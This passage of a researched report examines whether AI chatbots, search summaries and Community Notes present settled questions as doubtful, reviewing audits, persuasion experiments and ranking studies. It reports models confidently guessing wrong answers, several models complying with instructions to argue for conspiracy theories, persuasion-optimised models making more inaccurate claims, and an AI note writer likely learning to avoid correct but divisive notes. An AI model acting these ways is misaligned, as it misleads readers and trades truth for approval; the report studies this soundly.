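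None of the models shifted towards false balance when users expressed scepticism. On climate change, strong scepticism made Llama's rate of consensus-asserting phrases nearly triple, from 0.066 to 0.185, while its rate of hedging and two-sided phrases stayed about the same. Qwen asserted the consensus somewhat more often, in a softer tone. Mistral hardly changed, apparently because its internal activity barely reflected the user's scepticism. Cheon trained a simple classifier to tell neutral from sceptical prompts using the models' internal activity, and it was right every time for Llama and Qwen but only 72% of the time for Mistral.

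This firmness had limits. Llama's rebuttals of vaccine myths became slightly weaker as the user became more sceptical. In longer conversations about climate change, where the user grew more sceptical over five rounds, Llama's overall assertiveness score barely changed, from 2.63 to 2.54, but its score fell by 0.38 on plain statements of fact and rose by 0.50 on rebuttals of myths. A user who keeps expressing doubt may therefore get firm rejections of false claims but weaker statements of what is true.

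These models are far smaller than the ones behind commercial chatbots, and counting phrases is a crude way to assess an answer. But the experiment shows that sceptical users don't always get false balance, even from models that cost little to run.

### Google's summaries and their sources

Xu and colleagues audited Google's AI Overviews for trending searches and found that 89% of the Overviews' claims agreed with the pages they cited. Agreement was 94.8% for health and 91.8% for science, though the health figure comes from only 74 Overviews because few trending searches were about health. Agreement was only 48.2% in the climate category, but most of those searches were for weather forecasts, which had changed by the time the researchers saved the cited pages. The audit therefore provides almost no evidence about how Google summarizes climate science.

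The Overviews also cited more credible sites, on average, than the ordinary results beside them. On a credibility scale from 0 to 1, the cited sites averaged 0.73, compared with 0.65 for sites on the first page of results. Social media and similar sites made up 14% of the Overviews' links but 41% of the first-page links.

The audit checked whether claims matched their sources, which doesn't establish that the claims were true. The AI company Oumi measured truth more directly for *The New York Times*, as The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports. Oumi ran 4,326 searches using SimpleQA, a set of factual questions compiled by OpenAI. The Overviews were right 85% of the time in October, when they used Gemini 2, and 91% in February, after Google had switched to Gemini 3. Over the same period, correct answers became harder to check, as the share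 that the linked pages didn't fully support rose from 37% to 56%.

Google said the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains mistakes and doesn't resemble what people search for. Oumi also relied on its own AI model to judge the answers. The Decoder adds that SimpleQA includes only questions that at least one model got wrong, which inflates the error rate. The questions are about obscure details, such as when the Bob Marley Museum opened. An Overview said 1987 instead of 1986, but that error wouldn't make anyone doubt a settled question.

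### How doubt gets from a question into a summary

The museum's opening year also shows how a summary can go wrong when its sources conflict. Google drew on a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page that disagreed. A model can pick one version, report the disagreement, or assess which source is most reliable. Picking one risks false certainty, and reporting the disagreement creates false balance if one source is much better than the others. Xu and colleagues found conflicting sources behind only 1.4% of claims. But the searches in their study were mostly about sport and entertainment, and people who doubt a settled answer may word their searches in ways that bring up more conflicting sources.

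In *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*, Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam compared Google results for neutral searches with results for searches that a believer might type. They collected the results over a week in January 2026. The searches were about chemtrails, the theory that aircraft trails are part of a secret programme to change the weather or climate, and "15-minute cities", an urban planning idea that conspiracy theorists regard as a plot to monitor and control residents.

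Loaded searches produced noticeably different Overviews. Most still rejected the conspiracy theory, though they often did little more than call it misinformation. But for 15-minute cities, 12.5% of the Overviews presented false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. For example, when the team searched for "15 minute city versus smart cities control", the Overview described control as the point critics focus on, "blurring the lines between convenience and surveillance."

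Google told *The Conversation*, which published the team's article, that Overviews "aim to match content from the web to the words in your query". A summary could therefore represent the retrieved pages fairly but still misrepresent the evidence, because the query's wording affects which pages are retrieved. Suppose there are 1,000 web pages about 15-minute cities, of which 900 are accurate and 100 promote the conspiracy theory. The word "segregation" appears on 20 of the accurate pages and 60 of the others. If a neutral query retrieved eight of the 1,000 pages at random, typically one at most would be conspiratorial. If a query that included "segregation" retrieved eight of the 80 matching pages at random, typically six would be. The real system also favours reliable sites, so the shift would be smaller.

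Chemtrails caused less trouble, probably because the theory dates from the 1990s and many pages refute it. Google also demoted some results on the subject after researchers criticized the company in 2015. The question of vaccines and autism is more like chemtrails, since a loaded search would still find plenty of pages giving the settled answer.

Newer falsehoods are a harder test for chatbots. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested six popular chatbots on 15 false stories that Russia, China and Iran had spread since December 2025. For each story, they wrote a neutral question and one that assumed the story was true. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* reports that the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. When the testers asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all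 six rejected the premise.

Summaries above search results did worse. Google's debunked the stories most of the time, Bing's failed most of the time, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. NPR also counted how often each tool completely failed to challenge the false story, which for ordinary search results meant that every relevant link on the first page repeated it. Chatbots failed in this way less often than ordinary search results, and summaries failed more often. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the failed responses gave useful context and links.

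An answer was scored as a debunking only if it was correct from beginning to end. One answer from Meta AI repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation. Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, doubted that such a late caveat does much good. A reader might well come away unsure whether the false story was true.

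Wack's research suggests why AI tools have trouble with new stories. They make more mistakes when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce, and they may improve greatly once their training data includes fact-checks. Settled questions, almost by definition, have plenty of reliable sources.

### False certainty

An answer can also overstate the evidence. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts, looking for conclusions broader than the research supported. A model might turn "the drug reduced pain in 40 adults over six weeks" into "the drug reduces pain". DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases. Most of the models did so even when the prompt asked for accuracy, and newer ones tended to do worse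 than older ones.

Overgeneralizing from a study does little harm if the study agrees with the settled answer, but it matters more if the study is an outlier that contradicts it. Readers often need to know that such a study was small or looked at an unusual group to see why it doesn't overturn the rest of the evidence. If a summary omits those details, the result can look like a general finding and make the question seem open again.

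Models may also guess when they don't know. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures this with *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual recall that rewards correct answers, penalizes wrong ones and doesn't penalize declining to answer. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answered wrongly instead of declining, out of all those it didn't answer correctly. Rates varied widely among leading models in autumn 2026. The firm reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). Its October report, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, gave 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

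A model that guesses more often can still give more correct answers. Artificial Analysis scores Gemini 4 Carbon at 54 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 on the test's overall index, which runs from −100 to 100. If the index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, these figures imply that Carbon was right on about 59% of questions, wrong on 5%, and declined to answer the rest, while Opus was right on about 65% and wrong on 17%. Someone who asked both models every question would pick up more true claims from Opus, but also over three times as many false ones.

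These questions are hard because they were chosen to test the limits of what a model knows. No leading model needs to guess whether vaccines cause autism. Guessing is more likely to matter for details around a settled question, such as the size of a particular study, where a confident error could reduce a reader's trust in an answer that was otherwise right. Readers get few warnings that a model may be guessing. BMJ Group reports that chatbots in the health audit consistently answered with confidence, added few caveats, and declined only two of the 250 questions.

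### Chatbots compared with web search

The most useful way to judge how AI answers affect readers is to compare them with what readers would have used otherwise. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 1,147 people in the UK to research political subjects with either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or a search engine. Each person researched two of four subjects (climate change, COVID-19, immigration and criminal justice), and the other two served as a comparison. Participants rated their agreement with true and false statements about all four subjects before and after the research.

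Research made people believe more of the true statements and fewer of the false ones, about equally whether they used a chatbot or a search engine. In the statistical model, doing research had an effect of 0.26 on the gap between true and false beliefs, and using a chatbot had an estimated extra effect of 0.02. The interval around the extra effect runs from −0.09 to 0.13, so the chatbot's effect could have been anywhere from about a third smaller than the search engine's to 50% larger. Chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes, compared with about 20 for search engine users.

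In a separate experiment with 1,711 people, the team told GPT-4o either to support the user's existing beliefs or to argue for a randomly chosen view. Neither instruction detectably affected people's beliefs. This is mildly reassuring about flattery, but one short session can't show the effects of months of flattery.

The experiment gives limited support to the idea that chatbots bring people's beliefs closer together. Chatbots moved participants towards the truth, but so did search engines, which Farrell and Shalizi blame for helping dissenters find one another. This may be because participants were researching subjects the team had assigned, not looking for support for something they already wanted to believe.

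People also see AI summaries without looking for them. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025), 2,004 people saw imitation search pages on four debated health issues. Some pages had an AI summary that emphasized benefits, some had one that emphasized harms, and some had none. The table shows the summaries' effects in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
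|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the issue | +0.25 | −0.27 |
| Intention to act | +0.09 (no clear effect) | −0.21 |
| Support for related policies | +0.04 (no clear effect) | −0.23 |

An effect of 0.25 would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. Readers' attitudes shifted toward whichever side the summary emphasized, but only summaries emphasizing harms clearly changed what readers intended to do or which policies they supported. If this holds for vaccines, a summary that wrongly emphasized danger could have wider effects than one that correctly emphasized safety. Summaries of benefits changed attitudes more among people who knew little about the issue.

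Every summary in this experiment took a side, so the results can't show whether presenting a settled question as evenly balanced would make readers less sure. The team also measured participants' attitudes rather than how likely they thought a claim was to be true.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

People who have already made up their minds are harder to persuade. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it and explain their reasons. GPT-4 Turbo then argued with each of them, using evidence that addressed those reasons. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. Someone who began 80% sure of a theory would have ended at 64%, and so would still have leaned towards believing it. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*,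 a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims true and the rest misleading.

The journal *Science*, which published the paper, later issued an expression of concern. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. The researchers say a corrected analysis gives results of similar size, but *Science* was still checking it when it published the notice. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

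*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), a follow-up study, tested what makes these conversations work by changing one feature at a time across two experiments with 2,193 people. The second experiment used GPT-5.2. The effect persisted when the researchers told participants that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the conversation as a debate, halved the length of the model's replies, or told the model to inform people instead of persuading them. Only telling the model to argue without facts or reasoning weakened the effect substantially.

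This makes the result more relevant to ordinary use, because most chatbots are meant to inform rather than persuade. A single message tailored to the person's reasons also worked, so a long conversation may not be necessary. But a typical AI summary isn't tailored to a reader's reasons for doubting the settled answer. Someone who suspects a particular vaccine ingredient may get a general statement about safety that never mentions it. The participants had also agreed to take part in a study, whereas a committed believer might never ask a chatbot for the other side.

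The effect is smaller when less evidence exists. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments run within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Talking to an AI about these events lowered belief in conspiracy theories about them by about 7 points out of 100 compared with talking to it about something else, and by about 6 points compared with a plain list of known facts. In the Trump experiment, when little was known about the gunman, the model relied more on arguing that people should wait for evidence. People became less attached to the conspiracy theory but didn't trust the official explanation any more than before. That is a sensible response to an open question but would be a poor one to a settled question.

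### Arguing for the falsehood

Factual claims persuade people, and may do so even when they are false. For *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited 3,996 Americans and asked each to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI model then generated arguments either for or against that theory. Fact-checks rated 91% of the theories false. The table shows the average change in belief, in points out of 100.

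| Model | Arguing against the theory | Arguing for it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −12.9 | +11.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | −11.0 | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −17.1 | +23.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3 | +16.1 |
| Grok 4 | −18.5 | +20.9 |

GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories or argued against them, so belief in them fell by 14 points even when the model was instructed to raise it. The other models largely followed their instructions, so a company that wanted its chatbot to spread doubt about a settled question could probably make it do so.

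Suppose someone starts at 55% belief in a false theory and shifts by the average amount GPT-4o produced. If the model argues for the theory, they end at 67%, and their Brier score worsens from 0.30 to 0.45. If it argues against the theory, they end at 42%, and their score improves to 0.18. In the second case they are more accurate but hardly more certain, because 42% is about as far from a confident answer as 55%. Some people moved much further than average, however. In the team's first experiment, 16% of those who heard arguments against a theory moved at least 40 points away from it, while 7% of those who heard arguments in favour moved at least 40 points towards it.

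Telling GPT-4o to be accurate removed most, but not all, of its ability to mislead. When it argued for a theory under this instruction, only 5.9% of its checkable claims were false. But it could still choose suggestive facts and leave out their context, as Weatherall and colleagues' propagandist does with real studies. A fact-checker checking each claim in such an answer might find no errors.

After the model argued for a theory and then rebutted its own false claims, people believed the theory less than they had at the start. In the experiment with the four newer models, accurate arguments against a theory cut the proportion of people willing to share a post supporting it by 24 percentage points and raised the proportion willing to share one opposing it by 22. Arguments in favour had much less effect. The posts were mock-ups, but if people behave the same way on real platforms, AI answers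 could slightly improve what appears in other people's feeds.

### More persuasive, less accurate

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of AI persuasion, examined what makes a chatbot convincing and how this affects its accuracy. In the study, 76,977 people in the UK talked about one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them. The researchers also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

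Models were most persuasive when the prompt told them to concentrate on facts and evidence. They then moved opinions by 10.6 percentage points on average, compared with 8.3 when the prompt simply told them to be persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the person added less than one point. Of the claims the models made, 81% were accurate, but the more persuasive models and methods tended to be less accurate.

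| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Open models choosing the reply most likely to persuade | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |

With the newer GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims also dropped from 78% to 62% when the prompt emphasized information. The researchers estimate that combining the most persuasive methods would move opinions by 15.9 points, and that almost 30% of the claims would be inaccurate.

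False claims don't seem to make these models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but didn't persuade more people. They also found no sign that inaccurate claims helped after accounting for the total number of claims. A model pushed to produce 25 facts in one conversation may run out of accurate ones. In principle, then, a company could make a model more persuasive without making it less truthful, as some of El and Zou's results in *Moloch's Bargain* also suggest.

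The study concerned opinions on policy, and the models were used to persuade people. Someone who asks whether humans are warming the planet usually gets a few sentences rather than a seven-turn debate. The researchers doubt that many people would have such long conversations outside a paid survey. The effect also faded, with 36% to 42% of it left after a month. The greater concern is that if companies train ordinary chatbots to win users' agreement, they might unintentionally cause the chatbots to make more claims and get more of them wrong.

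### Where the errors fall

The evidence fits the view that AI answers bring readers' beliefs closer together better than the view that they systematically create doubt, at least for settled questions that many reliable sources cover. Chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, even when researchers tried to provoke bad answers, and people who used chatbots to research political subjects ended up believing more true statements and fewer false ones. Audits found false balance, but mainly in response to loaded questions or on subjects with few good sources. None found a general tendency to present settled answers as doubtful. The reader experiments used models that companies have since replaced, and those models differed in how easily instructions could get them to promote falsehoods. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote conspiracy theories, while Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually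 complied.

Some errors are more likely to reach particular readers. Anyone could see a wrong opening date for a museum, but an Overview that treats a conspiracy theory as one side of a debate is more likely to reach someone who searched in the theory's own terms, so the people with the most to learn may get the worst answers.

AI answers could make a population better informed but slightly more divided on the same question. Suppose half of an audience gives a true claim an 80% probability and the other half gives it 30%. The first half ask neutral questions, always get a clear answer, and raise their probability to 90%. The doubters ask loaded questions. Three-quarters of them get a clear answer and move to 40%, while the rest get a muddled one and stay at 30%. The audience's average Brier score improves from about 0.27 to 0.20, but the gap between the two halves' average probabilities grows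 from 50 to 52.5 percentage points.

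## Ranking for approval across opposed groups

Engagement-based ranking can promote a post because its opponents argue with it, whereas bridging-based ranking promotes a post only if people on both sides approve of it. Aviv Ovadya and Luke Thorburn describe the general idea in *Bridging Systems*, a report for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They wanted to reduce destructive division, not error, so bridging makes people better informed only if opposed groups tend to approve of the same true statements. Community Notes, X's system for correcting misleading posts, is a good place to check whether they do, because it uses bridging to decide which corrections people see.

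### How Community Notes scores a note

Volunteers write short notes on posts they think are misleading, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X doesn't ask the raters about their politics. It infers their viewpoints from how they rated other notes, as Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues (2025), in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*, explain. X also publishes the scoring code. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, give its central formula:

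predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes helpful, and i_u is how lenient this rater is. The last term is the rater's viewpoint factor times the note's, which is positive if the note suits the rater's side and negative if it doesn't. The note's own term, i_n, captures the approval that neither leniency nor viewpoint can explain. X shows a note when i_n passes a threshold, originally 0.40, which the example below uses.

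The algorithm picks the values that make its predictions most accurate, with a penalty for large values. The penalty is five times as heavy on μ, i_u and i_n as on the viewpoint factors. When a note's quality and its political appeal could both explain the ratings, the algorithm therefore attributes the ratings mostly to political appeal.

Suppose raters fall into two camps, with viewpoint factors of 1 and −1. A "helpful" rating counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, μ is 0.2, and no rater is unusually lenient. A note has 100 raters, 80 from the first camp and 20 from the second. If everyone in the first camp rates it helpful and everyone in the second rates it not helpful, the formula fits exactly when the note's own term is 0.3 and its viewpoint factor is 0.5, because 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.

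| Note | First camp's average | Second camp's average | Average of all ratings | Note's own term | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loved by one camp, rejected by the other | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.80 | 0.30 | No |
| Mildly liked by both | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Loved by one camp, unrated by the other | 1.0 | – | 1.00 | 0.13 | No |

A simple average would put the second note last. The first two rows leave out the penalty, which would lower both terms without changing the outcome. In the third row, any note term and viewpoint factor that add up to 0.8 would fit the ratings, so the penalty alone determines the split. The penalty is smallest when the viewpoint factor is five times the note term.

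Chuai and colleagues worked with code from 2024. In June 2026, X's own team still described a viewpoint factor learned from past ratings, and added that a note effectively needs ten ratings before X will show it (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*). One of the further checks blocks a note whose support comes mainly from one side, even if it has dozens of ratings and most are positive, according to R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes*.

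### What notes do to a post, and how often they appear

Notes slow the spread of the posts they appear on. Miller and colleagues cite one study in which reposts dropped by 46% after a note appeared, and another in which notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average and roughly doubled the odds that the author would delete them. X doesn't attach notes at random, so such estimates depend on comparing posts that have notes with similar posts that don't, and they don't measure whether notes change what readers believe.

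How much a note reduces a post's total reposts depends heavily on when it appears. If a note halves all later reposts, but 80% of reposts would have come before it, the total falls by only 10%. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found that notes appeared an average of 65.7 hours after the post. ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, put the average delay at 46 hours for false claims about two American hurricanes in 2024. According to a report described by Fortune (2025), a note took 14 days to go live, down from more than 100 in 2022.

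R Street's figure is much lower, a median of about six hours for notes that received a verdict. It measures time from when the note was written, not from when the post appeared, and a median doesn't reflect how long the slowest notes take. A typical successful note probably now takes less than a day, with a minority slow enough to raise the average. X announced a pilot of a new scoring method in November 2025 after complaints about delay, according to a public comment published by the Oversight Board (2025), the body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions.

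Most notes never appear on X. Chuai and colleagues examined 437,396 notes from November 2022 to mid-2024, of which X showed 10.0%. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found a similar share, 11.5%, in a larger set running to mid-2025. R Street's figures suggest that few of the unseen notes were rejected outright. Between September 2025 and March 2026, X showed 8.9% of human-written notes. These made up 68.5% of the notes that reached a verdict, so only about 13% of human-written notes reached one. The rest had too few ratings or no agreement between the sides.

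A note that passes may later disappear. In Chuai and colleagues' data, 30.2% of the notes that X showed were later removed from view, leaving about 7% of all notes on display. Notes received many ratings once they were visible. People who usually agreed with a note's writer became more favourable, while those who usually disagreed became less favourable. The second group gave only 7.9% of the ratings in the eight hours around a note's first appearance, but when the team reran the algorithm without that group's ratings, the scores of the notes that had disappeared rose more than those of the others.

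The team concludes that notes disappear more because of polarized or strategic rating than because of poor quality. Columbia Journalism Review describes one case of strategic rating, in which a conspiracy account asked its 160,000 Telegram subscribers to vote down a note on one of its posts, and the note lost its helpful status after about a day. But X shows a note as soon as its score passes the threshold, so some notes would later fall below it as more ratings came in, even if everyone rated honestly.

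### Notes written by AI

In September 2025 X began to let AI systems propose notes, with human raters still deciding which ones people see. A year later, X was showing 86% more notes a day, according to Miller and colleagues. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed, but in June 2026 a single AI system run by X's own team, the Community Writer, produced 52% of the notes shown. On 42% of the posts with a visible note, only AI had written notes.

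In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with human notes on the same posts. Raters across the political spectrum judged the AI notes more favourably, and their comments suggest they found these notes less opinionated and better sourced. The same-post comparison matters because the posts that AI writers choose could partly explain why AI notes appear twice as often as human ones in R Street's figures (18.0% against 8.9%).

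Publishing more notes could also help keep volunteers. Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford (2025), in *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X*, found that people write more notes after X publishes one of theirs. It isn't clear whether an AI that writes a note before volunteers do would encourage or discourage them. In February 2026, X introduced a mixed system in which Grok drafts a note and contributors suggest changes (*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, 2026).

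The incentives for AI writers are less reassuring, because a correct note that gets stuck between the two sides counts against its writer once it has ten ratings. X sets each writer's daily limit by its hit rate, which is the share of its notes that X shows minus the share that raters find unhelpful. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. The Community Writer also predicts which notes raters will approve, holds back the others, and may delete a note after as few as three ratings if it looks likely to fail. It bases the decision to delete partly on how people with different viewpoints have rated the note so far.

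This saves volunteers' time, as intended. But an AI writer trained this way will probably learn to avoid questions that divide the sides, even when the evidence is clear. Miller and colleagues don't report whether that has happened. The researcher Renée DiResta also built an AI writer, and describes a practical obstacle in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026). Many government websites block bots, so hers often has to wait for a journalist to repeat what an election office has already published.

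### Applying the idea to a whole feed

Community Notes uses bridging to select corrections. To rank ordinary posts the same way, a platform needs to know which posts would reduce hostility, and clicks don't show that. In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) proposed using measures from social science surveys. They turned the definitions of eight anti-democratic attitudes into instructions for scoring posts, and GPT-4's scores correlated at 0.75 with those of human coders. Piccardi and colleagues later used the same eight attitudes to rerank real feeds on X.

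The team then tested feeds that moved high-scoring posts down. One experiment used human scores and had 1,380 American partisans, and another used GPT-4's scores and had 558 people. In both, dislike of the other party was 0.25 standard deviations lower than with an engagement-ranked feed. The experiments used prepared feeds of political posts, which were more political than most people's feeds.

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested several such ideas for longer. Stray and colleagues held a competition for new ranking algorithms, chose three entries and added two of their own. They randomly assigned people to one of the five algorithms, which a browser extension applied to their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds from September 2024 to February 2025. A control group kept the platforms' ranking. The table gives each algorithm's effect on affective polarization, in standard deviations.

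| Ranking | What it did | Affective polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments showing compassion, curiosity or reasoning | No clear effect |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, attacks on identity and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions | No clear effect |
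| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones predicted to appeal to both parties | No clear effect |
| Add News | Inserted news on subjects that interested the user, from 95 credible outlets of varied politics | −0.044 |

All five estimates pointed towards less polarization, with a combined effect of −0.027, enough to move someone from the middle of a group to about the 51st percentile. On the 100-point scales, the gap between people's ratings of the two parties narrowed by 1.5 points, partly because people rated their own party less warmly. The differences between the rankings are too uncertain to show which worked best. Stray and colleagues planned to test ten main outcomes, so one would fairly often look significant by chance. But the effect is close to what Piccardi and colleagues found on X, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

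People with the new rankings spent 0.32 minutes a day longer on X, but 0.37 minutes less on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit. A platform might therefore lose little by switching, and X might even gain. Users did report slightly worse experiences on the platforms, especially with Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants kept their ordinary feeds on their phones. If a platform changed everyone's feed, the effect might be larger, and people might also change what they write. However, the participants were mostly Democrats, and only 3,739 of the 9,386 completed the final survey.

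Even extra news in the feed didn't measurably improve people's news knowledge. To test this, participants saw five recent headlines, two of them altered to be false, and answered whether each event had happened. This test couldn't have detected a change in belief about vaccines or the climate. People could answer "unsure", so the data may also contain information about uncertainty, but the paper combines the answers into a single index.

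Diverse Approval is the closest of the five to Community Notes, and its scoring shows how bridging could work against a settled answer. GPT-4o mini rated from 1 to 5 how valuable and engaging a post would be to an average Democrat and an average Republican. A post needed at least 3 from both, and its score was the lower of the two. Suppose a post stating that vaccines don't cause autism gets 5 from one party and 2 from the other, while a post advising parents to talk to their doctor gets 4 from both. The ranking would exclude the first and promote the second. The second post contains nothing false, but it wouldn't help a reader who was unsure whether vaccines cause autism.

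### When the settled answer belongs to one side

The same difficulty arises with corrections. In the two-camp example, a note passes if the average of the two camps' ratings is at least 0.6. If one camp gives a correct note on vaccines and autism 0.95, the other has to give it at least 0.25. If the second camp gives it 0.20, the note fails, no matter how small that camp is. A note claiming that vaccines do cause autism would fail too, probably by more. X would show neither note, and the original post would appear without a correction.

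*Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) warns that this approach can suppress fact-checks of politically sensitive claims even when the facts are clear. The best-documented example is in DiResta's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (2026). In June 2026, posts on X claimed that Spencer Pratt, a conservative candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, had received none of the 24,000 votes in a late update. In fact, an automated news feed had added the other candidates' votes a minute before his. He received 21,870 votes in that update, more than either of his main rivals, and a federal prosecutor from the Trump administration called the claim false.

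DiResta found 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim. The posts had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one of the notes were accurate, and eight argued that the claim was true. X showed none of the 60. A tool that separates deadlocked notes from those with too few ratings classified nearly all of them as deadlocked. One of Grok's drafts also got the story wrong at first, because it checked that the screenshot was real but not what it meant.

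That example covers only one new rumour, and broader figures are harder to interpret. CCDH (2024), a campaign group, found that X never showed 74% of accurate notes on US election misinformation. The 26% that did appear is well above the usual 10% or so, and many of the others may have lacked ratings. R Street found that X showed 5.7% of human-written political notes, compared with 8.9% of all human-written notes. Miller and colleagues report that 54% of undecided notes had fewer than ten ratings. The other 46% had enough to pass in principle, so deadlock must be common, though their paper doesn't break this down by subject.

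Chuai and colleagues estimate that, once X had shown a note, its odds of later disappearing were about 17% higher if the post concerned health and 18% higher if it concerned politics, but 31% lower if it concerned science. A post about vaccines might count as all three, and the effects would then almost cancel out. The estimates don't cover notes that never appeared.

The rule can block a correct note on a settled question when the people who reject the answer are concentrated in one camp. The formula gives each rater a single viewpoint factor, which captures the main division among raters. If a fifth of each camp thinks vaccines cause autism, both camps give the correct note about 0.8, the note's own term is 0.6, and it passes easily. If the same number of doubters all belong to a small second camp, the note fails. Two countries could therefore have the same expert consensus and the same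 level of public doubt, but users would see a correction only in the country where doubt doesn't follow party lines.

### The defence of a high bar

Keith Coleman, who runs Community Notes, told Fortune (2024) that the high bar for showing notes makes them effective and keeps the trust of people with different perspectives. He said thousands of notes on elections and politics had met it that year. On this view, a correction that one side regards as partisan would do little for the people who most need it, and would make them less willing to believe the next one. ISD also raises the possibility that confidence in the whole programme would fall if X showed notes more often.

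The notes that pass tend to be right. One study cited by Miller and colleagues found that 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. This answers the fear that a crowd would approve falsehoods. The objection, though, is that the crowd leaves accurate notes unapproved, which can happen even when nearly every note it approves is accurate.

The results for AI-written notes are the better reply. X showed 15.8% of AI writers' political notes, nearly three times the share for human writers, and in Li and Bakker's experiment raters on all sides preferred the AI's notes to human notes on the same posts. If neutral wording and good sources can win over some of the other side, then part of the apparent veto is a reaction to how people write about their opponents. Human contributors tend to write notes on the other party's posts, and they may not try very hard to win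 its approval. Better writing isn't always enough, though, since the thirteen notes on the Pratt rumour written entirely by AI failed along with the others.

Nobody seems to have tested the claim about trust directly. X could test it by lowering the threshold for showing notes on a random selection of posts about settled questions, then asking readers how much they trust Community Notes and how likely they think the disputed claim is to be true. If trust held up, the high threshold would be keeping accurate information from readers without protecting trust. If trust fell mainly among people who reject the settled answer, X would have to weigh their trust against the effect on everyone else's beliefs of seeing the post without a correction.

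Chuai and colleagues suggest a compromise in which expert fact-checkers take the lead on high-stakes or politically charged subjects and the crowd handles the rest. Experts could then state a settled answer without needing approval from opposed groups. But many readers distrust experts on those same subjects, which was much of the reason for asking the crowd.

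## Ranking for the accuracy of the audience's beliefs

In a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Jason Burton of the University of Copenhagen proposed intelligence-based ranking, which promotes posts that should make people's beliefs more accurate. A platform using it would judge a feed by whether its readers end up closer to the truth. Posts wouldn't need approval from both sides, whereas bridging can keep a correct post about vaccines out of sight because one side dislikes it.

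Burton objects to the simpler plan of promoting accurate posts and removing false ones, because it requires someone to know the truth already and because removing posts raises concerns about censorship. Promoting users with a record of good forecasts wouldn't work on most platforms, because few people have such a record. He turns instead to research on crowds. The average of many independent guesses is often more accurate than the individual guesses, because errors partly cancel out, and a mix of viewpoints protects a group from a shared bias. An algorithm might therefore improve a group's beliefs using only information about who believes what.

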